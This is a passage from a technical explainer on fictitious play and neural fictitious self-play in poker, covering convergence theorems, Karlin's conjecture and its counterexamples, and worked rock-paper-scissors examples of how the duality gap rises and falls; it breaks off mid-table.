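Schulze's version also simplifies the choice of action. At each information set, it picks the action that would be best if both players followed their average strategies afterwards. In Kuhn poker, for example, the value of checking a king depends on whether the player will call a later bet. A best response assumes the player will choose the better of calling and folding, while Schulze's method assumes the player's average behaviour so far. The program only has to count how often each action was best, so it can work in whole numbers and avoid accumulating rounding errors.

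Schulze argues that this method converges to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, adapting a proof by Hofbauer and Sorin for continuous best-response dynamics. Their proof relies on the payoff of a best response being a convex function of the opponent's strategy. The payoff of Schulze's locally best actions also depends on the player's own average, and Schulze states, without deriving it, that the necessary convexity still holds. The same argument is meant to cover best responses averaged action by action, the procedure that behaved noisily in Heinrich and colleagues' test. A noisy run of 400,000 rounds cannot rule out eventual convergence, but the guarantee for XFP is better supported. In Schulze's own tests, on a poker model with 100 possible hands and at most one raise, the errors of the new method, XFP and counterfactual regret minimization fell at similar rates.

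These methods update every information set in every round, but players who learn only from actual play can update only the information sets they reach. For such players, a convergence theorem covers games with no chance moves in which everyone receives the same payoff. It shows that the possible gain from changing the action at any single information set tends to zero, provided that this gain never rises in a round where play does not reach that information set. Games of perfect information always satisfy this condition.

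That can still fall short of a Nash equilibrium if a player moves more than once. Suppose a single player can stop and earn 1, or continue and then choose between 0 and 2. If the player's average strategy at the second decision is always to take 0, stopping looks better at the first. The player then never reaches the second decision, so the average strategy there never changes and the player never discovers the 2. Updating every information set in every round avoids this problem.

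In a related theorem, players sometimes repeat their previous action even when another looks better, and recent rounds count for more in the average. If no two endings have the same payoff, play eventually settles on a single path through the game with probability one. Neither theorem applies to poker, where the players have opposed interests and the cards are random.

### Learning from sampled hands

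XFP goes through the whole game in every round, which takes a great deal of computation in limit Texas hold'em. Heinrich and colleagues therefore also designed *fictitious self-play*, which replaces both steps of XFP with learning from sampled hands. It needs only a simulator that deals the cards and applies the rules.

Each player approximates a best response with reinforcement learning, by trying actions and learning from the resulting payoffs. The player approximates its average strategy with supervised learning, by training a model to predict recorded examples, in this case its own past actions. The simplest model counts how often the player took each action at each information set.

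Counting gives the correct realization weights as long as the player samples whole hands. In the queen example, suppose the player always holds the queen and plays 1,000 hands with each strategy against an opponent who always bets after a check. The old average checks 1,000 times and calls 1,000 times. The reply always bets, so it contributes no decisions after a check. The recorded probability of calling is therefore 1, which is correct.

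The counts are reliable only if each strategy faces the same opponent behaviour. If the opponent bets more often while the player is sampling one of the strategies, that strategy's calls and folds will carry too much weight. The opponent must also take every available action with positive probability, or the samples will miss parts of the game. Heinrich and colleagues sample against the opponent's current average strategy. This average changes more and more slowly, so they expect the resulting bias to fade.

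In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. It plays some hands in which both players use a mixture of their average strategies and their latest approximate best responses. The *mixing parameter* η is the probability of using the best response.
2. It plays further hands in which one player always uses the best response and the opponent uses the mixture.
3. It stores what happened in two memories for each player, one for learning the best response and one for learning the average strategy.
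4. It updates both strategies from these memories.

If η = 1/k in round k, the mixture equals the fictitious-play average updated with the latest reply, so playing against it provides the right experience for learning the next reply.

The players don't need to learn each best response from scratch. Suppose a reply falls short of the best response by ε, and the opponent's average then moves by a step of size α. If R is the range of possible expected payoffs, Heinrich and colleagues show that the old reply now falls short by at most

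ε + α(R − ε).

In Kuhn poker R is at most 4, so with α = 1/100 an old, exact best response earns at most 0.04 chips less than the new one. A little learning in each round might be enough to stay close to the best response, though Heinrich and colleagues leave open whether this guarantees convergence.

In Heinrich and colleagues' Leduc experiments, the memory for learning best responses held 40,000 hands per player, and each round replaced only a few of them. Without a correction, the newest opponent strategy would have had too little influence on what the player learned, so they adjusted the mixing parameter η to compensate approximately.

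### Neural fictitious self-play

Counting actions separately at every information set is impractical in a game as large as Texas hold'em. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, used neural networks instead, which can apply what they learn in one situation to similar ones. Each player in *neural fictitious self-play* has two networks and two memories:

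| | For the best response | For the average strategy |
|---|---|---|
| What the network predicts | the payoff of each action | the player's own past best-response actions |
| What the memory contains | information set, action, reward and next information set | information set and action |
| Which hands it records | all hands | only hands played with the best response |
| What happens when it is full | new entries replace the oldest | new entries replace randomly chosen ones, with decreasing probability |
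| Size in Leduc poker | 200,000 entries | 2 million entries |

The first memory is used to learn a best response, which should reflect how the opponent plays now, so recent experience is most useful. The second is used to learn the average, which should reflect every past reply equally. It therefore uses *reservoir sampling*, which gives every entry so far the same chance of being in the memory. When Heinrich and Silver replaced reservoir sampling with a window of recent entries, the algorithm diverged in Leduc poker.

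At the start of each hand, a player chooses the approximate best response with probability η and the average strategy otherwise, and plays it for the whole hand. Heinrich and Silver set η to 0.1. If η were 0, a player would never use the best response and so would have no examples from which to learn the average. With η = 1, both players would always use their latest approximate best responses and never the average.

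Mixing in the best response also changes the target. If π is the opponent's average strategy and β the opponent's approximate best response, the player learns to respond to

π + η(β − π),

where the addition refers to mixing whole strategies. Fictitious play moves the average towards β, so this mixture anticipates where the opponent's average is going. Heinrich and Silver took the idea from work on continuous-time fictitious play, in which such anticipation can improve stability if η suits the game. In Leduc poker, progress stalled when they raised η to 0.5.

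### Errors from sampling and neural networks

Heinrich and colleagues base fictitious self-play on a more general form of fictitious play, introduced by Leslie and Collins in 2006, that allows for some error. The replies may fall short of best responses as long as the shortfall tends to zero, and the averages may contain errors as long as their accumulated effect dies away. The step sizes must also tend to zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. A neural network trained for a limited time on sampled hands may not meet these conditions.

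The best response contains errors partly because the network's payoff estimates are noisy and partly because the player sometimes chooses a random action to explore. In Leduc poker, Heinrich and Silver started with random actions 6% of the time and gradually reduced this to zero. Because the player records the actions actually taken, some of these random choices enter the average strategy. To isolate the effect of noise, Heinrich and Silver added random errors to the best-response step of XFP. More noise led to worse results, but XFP kept improving at every noise level they tried.

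The average has its own errors because the network learns from a limited sample of past actions and may not fit them exactly. Training it in small steps can also give recent replies more weight than old ones. Heinrich and Silver studied this effect by running XFP with a constant step size λ. A reply from k rounds ago then has weight λ(1 − λ)ᵏ in the average, so its influence fades over time. Setting λ = 1 gives best-response dynamics. For smaller constant steps, the exploitability appeared to level off rather than diverge.

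In limit Texas hold'em, Heinrich and Silver deliberately had the average-strategy network approximate an average that favours recent replies, whereas ordinary fictitious play weights all replies equally. Its memory held 30 million entries, and each new entry had at least a 25% chance of replacing an old one, however long training had lasted. At a 25% chance, an entry stays in memory while about 120 million new ones are generated, on average.

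## Does fictitious play converge in two-player games, and how fast?

Because XFP matches ordinary fictitious play, theorems about payoff tables also apply to poker. Fictitious play always converges in two-player zero-sum games, but how fast it converges is much harder to determine. A 1959 conjecture stated that the duality gap after t rounds is at most a constant times 1/√t, and mathematicians found counterexamples only between 2014 and 2026.

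### Robinson's theorem

In *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, Julia Robinson proved that the players' average strategies approach the set of equilibria in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Moon (2026) states the result precisely in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*. For any starting strategies, any tie-breaking rule and any ε > 0, there is a round after which the pair of averages stays within ε of the set of equilibria. The duality gap therefore tends to zero, and the worst-case payoff of each player's average strategy tends to the value of the game.

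The nearest equilibrium can keep changing, however. Moon's simplest example has two rows and three columns:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

The second player's only equilibrium strategy is column 3, which loses 1/4 against either row. The first player's equilibrium strategies are those that play row 1 with any probability between 1/4 and 3/4. Moon proved that if the first player starts with no history, the average frequency of row 1 never converges to any one of these probabilities, however the players break ties. While the average is strictly inside this range, the second player chooses column 3. Both rows have the same payoff against column 3, so the row with the higher total payoff stays ahead, and the first player repeats it until the average leaves the range.

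Moon's theorem covers games in which the first player's equilibria fill a region of positive size and all give every row positive probability. In such games, the second player has an equilibrium strategy that always plays a single column, whose payoffs are all equal. The theorem doesn't cover Kuhn poker, because the second player must randomise at equilibrium. Robinson's theorem implies that the first player's average strategy in Kuhn poker approaches the line of equilibria between a = 0 and a = 1/3, but neither theorem establishes whether it converges to a single value of a.

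The link between regret and the gap is not enough to prove convergence, because fictitious play can have high regret against an opponent who uses a different method. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows the tie-breaking rule can predict each of the player's moves and beat it. The player then loses one point every round, while the best fixed choice would at least have broken even, so the player's regret after T rounds is at least T. Any convergence proof must therefore use the fact that both players follow fictitious play.

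Robinson proved this by removing rows and columns one at a time. If every row and column is a best response at some point during a long stretch of play, no row or column's total payoff can have fallen far behind the best, which limits the duality gap. If some row or column is never a best response during that stretch, the players are in effect playing a smaller game, starting from the earlier totals, and the same argument applies to that game.

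### In continuous time, the gap falls as 1/t

Convergence is much easier to analyse if the players adjust continuously instead of in rounds. Each player plays a best response to the opponent's average play so far and switches as soon as another plan becomes better. Christopher Harris showed in 1998 that the gap then falls in proportion to 1/t.

The derivation uses the *cumulative gap*, which is time multiplied by the gap of the averages X and Y:

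t · Gap = maxᵢ (A · tY)ᵢ − minⱼ (Aᵀ · tX)ⱼ.

Here tX and tY list how much time each player has spent on each plan. The first term is the total payoff the first player's best plan would have earned against everything the second player has done. The second term is the total payoff the first player would have received if the second player had used their best plan against everything the first player has done.

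Suppose the current replies are row i and column j. The second player adds time to column j, so the total for row i grows at rate Aᵢⱼ. The first player adds time to row i, so the total for column j grows at the same rate, and the difference between the two totals stays constant.

Nothing changes when a player switches plans. At the moment of the switch the old and new plans have equal totals, so neither term jumps. If players remain indifferent for a while and mix several tied plans, both terms grow at the average payoff of the two mixtures, and the difference again stays constant. The cumulative gap therefore keeps its initial value C for ever, and

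Gap = C/t.

In *Continuous Guts Poker and Numerical Optimization of Generalized Recursive Games*, Buck, Lee and colleagues (2022) use fictitious play to solve Guts, a poker game in which players only decide whether to hold or drop their hands. They sketch a proof, in the form of an inequality, that the cumulative gap cannot grow.

The result doesn't depend on the number of plans. A player can win or lose at most 2 chips in a hand of Kuhn poker, so the gap at time 1 is at most 4 chips. Continuous fictitious play would reduce it to at most 0.01 chips by time 400. In Leduc poker, where a player can lose at most 13 chips, the same calculation gives a gap of at most 26/t chips at time t, even though each player has more than 10⁴³ plans.

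### Why rounds are slower

In a game played in rounds, each player commits to a reply for the whole round. If the players choose row i and column j in round t + 1, and these remain best responses after the round, both terms of the cumulative gap again grow by Aᵢⱼ, so the cumulative gap doesn't change. Markakis and Santorinaios prove more generally that if the replies stay best after a step of size η, the gap is multiplied by 1 − η. With the usual step of 1/(t+1), the factor is t/(t+1), which gives exactly the 1/t rate.

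But another plan may have overtaken i or j by the end of the round. Let g₁ be the amount by which the first player's new best row beats row i, in total payoff against all the second player's choices so far, including the latest one. Let g₂ be the corresponding amount for the second player. Then

(t+1) · Gap after round t+1 = t · Gap after round t + g₁ + g₂.

Neither g₁ nor g₂ can be negative. The cumulative gap never falls, as Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono also note in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019). It rises whenever a player discovers too late that another plan has become better, whereas a player in continuous time would have switched at the exact moment the plans tied. If the rise is large enough, the gap itself also goes up.

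The 1/t rate does not carry over to play in discrete rounds, although Harris believed it did. Each increase in the cumulative gap is no larger than the spread of payoffs in the game, so the speed of convergence depends on how often the best replies change and how much better the new replies are than the old ones. If the cumulative gap grew by a fixed amount every round, the duality gap would never shrink.

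Rock-paper-scissors is a good illustration. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, follows a run in which both players start with the same choice and break ties in the same order. They then always choose alike: rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. The runs get longer because the totals from earlier rounds keep growing, so it takes more and more rounds for a new choice to overtake the old one. After s runs the players have completed s² rounds, and the cumulative gap is about 4s/3. The gap is therefore about

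(4s/3) / s² = 4/(3√t).

| Rounds | Runs | Cumulative gap | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 4 | 0.444 |
| 36 | 6 | 8 | 0.222 |
| 900 | 30 | 40 | 0.044 |
| 90,000 | 300 | 400 | 0.0044 |

Halving the gap takes four times as many rounds, compared with twice as much time in the continuous version.

### Karlin's conjecture

Robinson's proof also contains a bound on the speed, which Harold Shapiro worked out in 1958. With m rows and n columns, it takes m + n − 2 removals to reduce the table to a single entry, and the gap after t rounds is at most

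C · t^(−1/(m+n−2)),

where C depends on the game but not on t. This is extremely slow. Kuhn poker has 27 rows and 64 columns, which gives t^(−1/89). Halving the bound takes 2⁸⁹ times as many rounds, or about 6 × 10²⁶ times.

Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap is always at most C · t^(−1/2), whatever the size of the table. This was plausible because some modified versions of fictitious play, such as those that add random noise to the totals before choosing a reply, achieve this rate. Fictitious play itself also seemed to achieve it in simulations.

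Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, disproved the conjecture in its original form, which allows ties between best responses to be broken arbitrarily. In their game, both players pick a number from 1 to n, and the first player wins one point if the numbers match. The first player's best response is the number the opponent has chosen most often, and the second player's is the number the opponent has chosen least often. They showed that some ways of breaking ties make the duality gap fall only as t^(−1/n).

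With two numbers, they break every tie in the way that makes the gap largest, and the rate is t^(−1/2). With three numbers, they repeatedly restart this two-number game inside the larger one. Suppose the first player has chosen all three numbers equally often, the second player's most frequent number is 3, and the cumulative gap is G. Play continues as follows:

1. For 3G rounds, the first player chooses only 3, while the second player chooses only 1 and 2. The second player has now chosen all three numbers equally often.
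2. For the next 6G rounds, both players choose only 1 and 2, as if starting the two-number game afresh. At the end the first player has again chosen all three numbers equally often.

The cumulative gap of a two-number game grows as the square root of the number of rounds, so each cycle adds an amount of order √G to G. After s cycles, G is of order s². Each cycle takes 9G rounds, so the total number of rounds, t, is of order s³. The gap is G/t, which is of order 1/s, or t^(−1/3). Restarting the three-number game inside a four-number game gives t^(−1/4), and so on.

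Without the restarts, the replies would change less and less often as the two-number game continued. But the restarts depend on someone breaking ties between replies differently at different times, specifically to keep the gap large. Daskalakis and Pan therefore left open a weaker form of Karlin's conjecture, in which the players break ties by a fixed order or at random. Their preliminary simulations with random tie-breaking, on these games and on randomly generated payoff tables, suggested that the t^(−1/2) rate might still hold.

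### Games where the conjecture holds

Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved the weaker conjecture for *diagonal* games, where the payoff is positive if the players' choices match and zero otherwise. These include the number-matching game of Daskalakis and Pan. If each player always breaks ties in the same order, play alternates between two kinds of phases. Each pair of consecutive phases adds at most a constant to the cumulative gap and lasts at least as many rounds as the cumulative gap at the start of the pair. In the slowest case, the cumulative gap after s pairs is proportional to s and the number of rounds played is proportional to s², so the gap after t rounds is of order t^(−1/2). They also proved that the gap falls no faster than this in the number-matching game.

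*Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves the same rate for larger versions of rock-paper-scissors. In these games, any number of actions are arranged in a circle, each action beats one neighbour and loses to the other, and the stakes can differ from pair to pair. Both players must start with the same strategy and use the same tie-breaking rule, which can be any rule. Their replies then move around the circle in a regular pattern, which limits the growth of the cumulative gap.

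Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues proved in *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) that the players' total regret can still grow at least as fast as √T when they take turns, as in Brown's original version.

### A slow game without ties

Wang disproved the weaker conjecture with a game of ten actions per player in which the gap falls only as t^(−1/3). Both players start with the same prescribed action, and each has only one best response in every later round, so no tie-breaking rule can speed up convergence.

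Nine of the actions form three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Smaller payoffs connect the copies, so playing in one copy raises the total payoffs of the actions in the next copy and lowers those in the remaining one. Play eventually moves to the next copy, and it keeps cycling through the three copies forever.

While each copy waits, the connecting payoffs also adjust its three totals, so that when its turn comes, the differences between them match an early point in an ordinary game of rock-paper-scissors. In phase k, the players repeat the part of that game from about round 36k² to about round 144k², so the phase lasts roughly 108k² rounds and adds about 8k to the cumulative gap. After k phases, the players have completed about 36k³ rounds, and the cumulative gap is about 4k². Dividing the cumulative gap by the number of rounds gives a gap of about 1/(9k), or about 0.37 t^(−1/3) after t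 rounds.

Wang found the connecting payoffs by setting up equations for these adjustments and searching for a solution by computer. The tenth action appears only in the first round. It gives the other nine actions unequal starting totals, including small differences that prevent later ties.

This slowdown matters even within the number of rounds a computer can run. All payoffs in Wang's game lie between −1 and 1, except those of the first-round action. Reducing the gap to 0.001 takes about 50 million rounds, compared with about 1.8 million in ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

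### Arbitrarily slow games

In November 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono showed that the rate can be slower still. For every integer k ≥ 2, they constructed a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap falls as t^(−1/k). As in Wang's game, both players start with the same prescribed action, and every later best response is unique. So no rate t^(−γ) with fixed γ > 0 holds for all games, because any k > 1/γ gives a counterexample.

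The construction starts with rock-paper-scissors, where k = 2, and repeatedly turns a game with rate t^(−1/k) into a larger one with rate t^(−1/(k+1)). An action's *score* is its total payoff against the opponent's past choices. The payoffs are symmetric and both players always choose the same action, so the cumulative gap is twice the highest score.

In the original game, play divides into numbered phases that get longer. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, phase q consists of 3q + 5 rounds of one action, 3q + 6 of the next and 3q + 7 of the last, and raises the highest score by 1. The enlarged game has its own, much longer cycles. For the step from k = 2 to k = 3, leaving out a scale factor, cycle q works like this:

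1. **Replay part of the original game.** The players go through phases q to 2q − 1 of rock-paper-scissors, which takes a number of rounds proportional to q² and raises the highest score by q.
2. **Detect the end.** A new *endpoint action* has a score that stays just below the highest one during the replay and overtakes it when phase 2q − 1 ends. Its payoffs copy those of one original action, with a correction that keeps track of how many phases remain. The players choose it once.
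3. **Reset the scores.** The endpoint action makes the first of several *reset actions* the best response. One group of reset actions lowers the scores of all the earlier actions, and another group raises them again. Afterwards the differences between the original actions' scores are those of phase q + 1, but all the scores are higher than when the cycle began.
4. **Begin the next cycle.** The players replay phases q + 1 to 2q + 1.

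The reset takes the players back to phase q + 1, where the runs are shorter. Without it, they would continue with phase 2q, and their replies would change less and less often. The reset restores only the differences between scores, because the highest score can never fall.

The reset also takes a number of rounds proportional to q². After q cycles, the highest score is therefore of order q² and the number of rounds t is of order q³, so the gap is of order 1/q, or t^(−1/3). In general, the q-th cycle adds on the order of q^(k−1) to the highest score and lasts on the order of q^k rounds. After q cycles, the highest score is of order q^k and t is of order q^(k+1), so the gap is again of order 1/q, which is now t^(−1/(k+1)).

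The hard part is finding fixed payoffs that make this work in every cycle. Because the game is symmetric, the same payoffs determine how the reset actions change the original actions' scores and how the original actions change the reset actions' scores. These payoffs must therefore restore the original scores during a reset and keep the reset actions from being chosen during a replay. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono write the run lengths and scores as polynomials in q. This turns the conditions on infinitely many cycles into a finite set of matrix equations, which they solve.

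Each enlargement uses only one copy of the original game and adds 2k + 3 actions (one endpoint action and two groups of k + 1 reset actions). Repeating a construction like Wang's, with three copies each time, would make the number of actions grow exponentially with k.

The researchers developed the construction in exchanges with ChatGPT and Gemini, then verified and simplified it. They also checked it in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. This check covers the unique best responses and the exact constant in front of t^(−1/k).

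These constants are tiny for the matrices they worked out. The table gives them for payoffs rescaled to lie between −1 and 1:

| k | Actions per player | Gap for large t | Extra rounds needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.108 · t^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| 3 | 11 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ · t^(−1/3) | 8 times as many |
| 4 | 20 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵⁶ · t^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |
| 5 | 31 | 1.4 × 10⁻³¹⁶ · t^(−1/5) | 32 times as many |

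By these formulas, the 11-action game has a smaller gap than the 4-action game until about round 10⁵⁷. With k = 4, the first cycle alone takes about 10⁶⁷ rounds. To simulate such runs exactly, the researchers had to verify and add up huge blocks of rounds at once. They chose the payoffs to make the proof work and do not claim that slow games need such extreme numbers. Indeed, they found a game with only seven actions and a rate of t^(−1/3).

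Even in the slowest known games, fictitious play converges much faster than Robinson's bound guarantees. With 20 actions per player, the construction gives a rate of t^(−1/4), while the bound guarantees only t^(−1/38). Nobody knows how slow fictitious play can be in a game of a given size when the players use a fixed tie-breaking rule, or which features of a game ensure the t^(−1/2) rate.

### What this means for poker

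Robinson's theorem guarantees that the duality gap tends to zero in every finite two-player poker game, including Kuhn and Leduc poker. But the general bound on the speed of convergence is too weak to be useful. Leduc poker has more than 10⁴³ plans per player, so halving the bound would take more than 2^(10⁴³) times as many rounds.

The bound also depends heavily on how one writes the game down. Removing the bad choices that Kuhn identified leaves the first player with three two-way choices and the second player with two. Fictitious play on the resulting 8-by-4 table of plans has a bound of t^(−1/10) instead of t^(−1/89), although the value of the game is the same. Halving this bound takes 1,024 times as many rounds, which is still far too slow for practical use.

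The better results for special games don't apply to Kuhn poker either, because its payoff table is neither diagonal nor a cycle in which each action beats the next. Ties between responses are also common in poker. For example, if the first player's average strategy never opens with a bet, all the second player's responses to a bet earn the same, but the choice among them affects the first player's next reply. A proof of a good convergence rate for poker would have to deal with such ties.

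The slow games are not poker games. Their payoffs were chosen to make one set of actions reset another at the right time. In the 11-action game, the nonzero payoffs range in size from about 10⁻²³ to about 3 million before rescaling. In Kuhn poker, every entry in the payoff table is an average over six deals, so it is a multiple of 1/6 of a chip between −2 and 2. This makes it implausible that Kuhn poker would reproduce that timing by accident, but it doesn't prove a faster rate. Wang's game also needs much less extreme payoffs, and a larger poker game has far more plans that could interact.

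Even without a theorem about the rate, a program can stop at a known accuracy, because it can compute the duality gap of the current average strategies as it runs. Robinson's theorem guarantees that the gap will eventually be small enough, but the number of rounds this takes is known only from running the program.

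## Why does the gap rise and fall while fictitious play converges?

Robinson's theorem guarantees that the duality gap tends to zero, but the gap may still rise in some rounds. A plot of fictitious play can also look unsettled because the players' replies, the averages of those replies and the gap of the averages all move, sometimes in different directions.

The earlier run of Kuhn poker, in which the players take turns, is an example. After three rounds, the first player's average had just reached an equilibrium strategy. The second player was then indifferent about bluffing with the jack and calling with the queen. Suppose the second player does both once more in round 3. From round 4 on, the second player's best response is to stop bluffing and fold the queen, while the first player keeps checking the jack and calling with the queen. (We assume that the first player still always bets the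 king.) The shortfall of each average, meaning how much worse than the value of the game it does against the best reply, then changes as follows:

| After round | First player's shortfall | Second player's shortfall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 4 | 0.028 | 0.139 | 0.167 |
| 6 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.111 |
| 9 | 0.074 | 0 | 0.074 |

The first player's average strategy moves away from equilibrium for six rounds in a row, but the gap still falls each round because the second player's average improves faster than the first player's gets worse. By round 9 the second player's average is exactly the equilibrium strategy, so all of the remaining gap comes from the first player.

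### When the gap can rise

Suppose row i is the first player's best response to the average Y, and column j is the second player's best response to the average X. Both averages now move a fraction η of the way towards these replies. Against the new averages, row i earns

(1 − η)(AY)ᵢ + ηAᵢⱼ,

and column j concedes

(1 − η)(AᵀX)ⱼ + ηAᵢⱼ.

If i and j are still best responses after the step, these two numbers are the two terms of the new gap. The payoff Aᵢⱼ appears in both, so it cancels when we subtract, and

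new gap = (1 − η) × old gap.

Markakis and Santorinaios prove that the gap must fall as long as both players' replies remain best responses, however the averages change.

It can rise only if some other plan has overtaken i or j by the end of the round. As before, let g₁ and g₂ be the amounts by which the new best plans beat the old ones in total payoff over all rounds so far. In simultaneous fictitious play, where η = 1/(t+1),

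Gap after round t+1 = (t · Gap after round t + g₁ + g₂) / (t+1).

The right-hand side is larger than the old gap exactly when g₁ + g₂ is larger than the old gap. A plan that overtakes by less than the old gap slows the fall without reversing it. This threshold gets lower as the gap shrinks, so a plan that would only slow the fall early in a run may cause a rise if it overtakes by the same amount later.

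Markakis and Santorinaios also prove that a best response with no ties stays best after any sufficiently small step. If neither player is indifferent, a short enough step towards the two replies therefore always lowers the gap, and a rise means the step was too long. Some modified algorithms use this fact to choose the step size by optimisation. With ties, there may be no short enough step. If two plans are tied for best, even a tiny step raises the gap if the plan the player didn't pick beats the chosen one against the opponent's new reply by more than the gap.

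### Ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough that we can trace every rise in the gap. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Both players start with rock, and when two actions tie for best, they stay with the one they are playing. As a result, they always choose the same action, so one list of scores describes both. An action's score is the total payoff it would have earned against all the opponent's choices so far, and H is the highest of the three scores.

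| Round | Both play | Rock's score | Paper's score | Scissors' score | H | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | paper | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | paper | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | paper | −3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 5 | scissors | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 6 | scissors | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 7 | scissors | 0 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 0.57 |
| 8 | scissors | 1 | −3 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
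| 9 | scissors | 2 | −4 | 2 | 2 | 0.44 |
| 10 | scissors | 3 | −5 | 2 | 3 | 0.60 |

The best fixed action would have won H over t rounds, or H/t per round. This is true for both players, so

Gap = 2H/t,

the form that Abernethy and colleagues use to analyse their slow games. H can never fall. Both players choose the action with the highest score, and an action draws against itself, so that score stays where it is. Another score can only catch up with it or pass it.

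The gap therefore has a sawtooth shape. While H stays the same, the gap falls because t grows, from 4/4 in round 4 to 4/9 in round 9. Rock and scissors are then tied at 2. The players stay with scissors, which gives rock another point, so H becomes 3 and the gap rises to 6/10. The gap has to rise in this round because g₁ and g₂ are both 1, and their sum of 2 is larger than the previous gap of 4/9.

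The replies never get closer to equilibrium. In every round both players choose the same action, and each could win 1 by switching to the action that beats it, so the gap of the last iterate is always 2.

The average circles around the equilibrium, where the players choose each action a third of the time. After round 10, the players have chosen rock, paper and scissors with frequencies 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. They then play rock for nine rounds. The average moves towards the equilibrium until round 14, then away from it for the remaining five rounds. Between rounds 14 and 18, the straight-line distance from the equilibrium grows from 0.15 to 0.24, yet the gap falls from 0.43 to 0.33.

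### Longer runs and smaller jumps

The players choose rock once, then paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times, and so on. Each run after the second is three rounds longer than the one before, because the next action starts further behind in total payoff against the opponent's past play.

The run of rock that begins after round 10 lasts nine rounds because paper needs nine points to overtake rock and gains one per round. Paper's score was 1 while the players were choosing paper, and it then fell by one point in each of the six rounds of scissors. Paper must regain those six points, plus the two points by which H has risen in the meantime, plus one more to get ahead. By the same calculation, every later run is three rounds longer than the one before it.

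After k runs, H = k and the players have completed 1 + 3k(k − 1)/2 rounds. The table shows the gap just before and just after the jump at the end of a run:

| Run | Last round of the run | Gap before the jump | Gap after the jump | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 50% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.444 | 0.600 | 35% |
| 4 | 19 | 0.333 | 0.421 | 26% |
| 10 | 136 | 0.1333 | 0.1471 | 10% |
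| 100 | 14,851 | 0.01333 | 0.01347 | 1% |

Every jump adds 1 to H, which matters less as H grows. In later runs, the k-th jump raises the gap by a fraction of about 1/k, and the next run lowers it by a fraction of about 2/k. The gap therefore tends to zero, although it continues to jump.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues found the same pattern in their larger versions of rock-paper-scissors, where the stakes can differ from pair to pair. H can rise only when the players switch actions, and then by no more than the largest stake. Each run lasts at least a constant times H, minus another constant, so the runs between these rises get longer.

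### How ties change the curve

The rule for breaking ties has a large effect on the size of the jumps. The next table compares three rules in the same game from the same start:

| What both players do in a tie | Lengths of the runs | Gap after round 10 | Gap after round 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to the action that is catching up | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, ... | 0.200 | 0.0002 |
| Prefer rock to paper and paper to scissors | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, ... | 0.400 | 0.0134 |
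| Stay with the current action | 1, 3, 6, 9, 12, ... | 0.600 | 0.0164 |

Under the first rule, the players switch at the moment of the tie, as they would in continuous time. No action gets ahead of the one they are playing, so H stays at 1 and the gap is exactly 2/t, with no jumps. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that H stays constant under this rule for a circle of any size, if all the stakes are equal and both players start with the same single action.

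In rock-paper-scissors, a fixed order of preference cannot make a player switch at every tie, because the player would have to prefer paper to rock, scissors to paper and rock to scissors, which is not a ranking. Abernethy and colleagues analyse the effect of a ranking in a diagonal game where one player tries to match the other's number. A player moves to a higher-ranked number as soon as it ties, and the cumulative gap (t times the gap) stays the same. A player moves to a lower-ranked number only once it is strictly better, and by then the cumulative gap has risen by 1. With n numbers to choose from, a player can move up the ranking at most n − 1 times in a row, so each player causes a rise at least once in every n switches.

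The jumps also occur without ties. Abernethy and colleagues' slow games start from a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the initial scores differ by fractions, so no two actions are tied when the players choose. Each new action then overtakes the old one by a third of a point. H still rises at every switch, but by 1/3 instead of 1.

### Averages that never settle

Rock-paper-scissors has only one equilibrium for the average strategy to approach. In a game with many equilibria, the average can also move among them, and the gap does not measure this movement.

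Moon starts with a game in which the first player chooses between two rows that both always pay 0. Every strategy is an equilibrium strategy and the gap is always zero, so the player's average strategy depends only on the tie-breaking rule. If the player always picks the first row, the average converges to that row. If the player picks at random, it converges to an even mix of the two. Under a third rule, the average never converges. The player writes the frequency of the second row so far as a fraction in lowest terms, then picks the second row if the numerator is odd and the first row if it is even, with exceptions when the frequency is exactly 0 or 1. The frequency then returns to 1/2 after 2, 4, 8, 16, ... rounds and to 2/3 after 3, 6, 12, 24, ... rounds.

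In Moon's game with two rows and three columns, a better tie-breaking rule doesn't help. Columns 1 and 2 pay the first player 1 if the row has the same number and 0 if not, while column 3 always pays 1/4. The second player's best response depends on how often the first player has chosen row 1:

- below 1/4, it is column 1;
- between 1/4 and 3/4, it is column 3;
- above 3/4, it is column 2.

Column 3 treats the two rows alike, so the first player chooses row 1 if column 1 has come up more often than column 2, and row 2 if it has come up less often. Suppose the players start with row 1 and column 3, and stay with their current choices in a tie. The average then swings back and forth across the whole range of equilibria:

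| After round | Frequency of row 1 | Gap |
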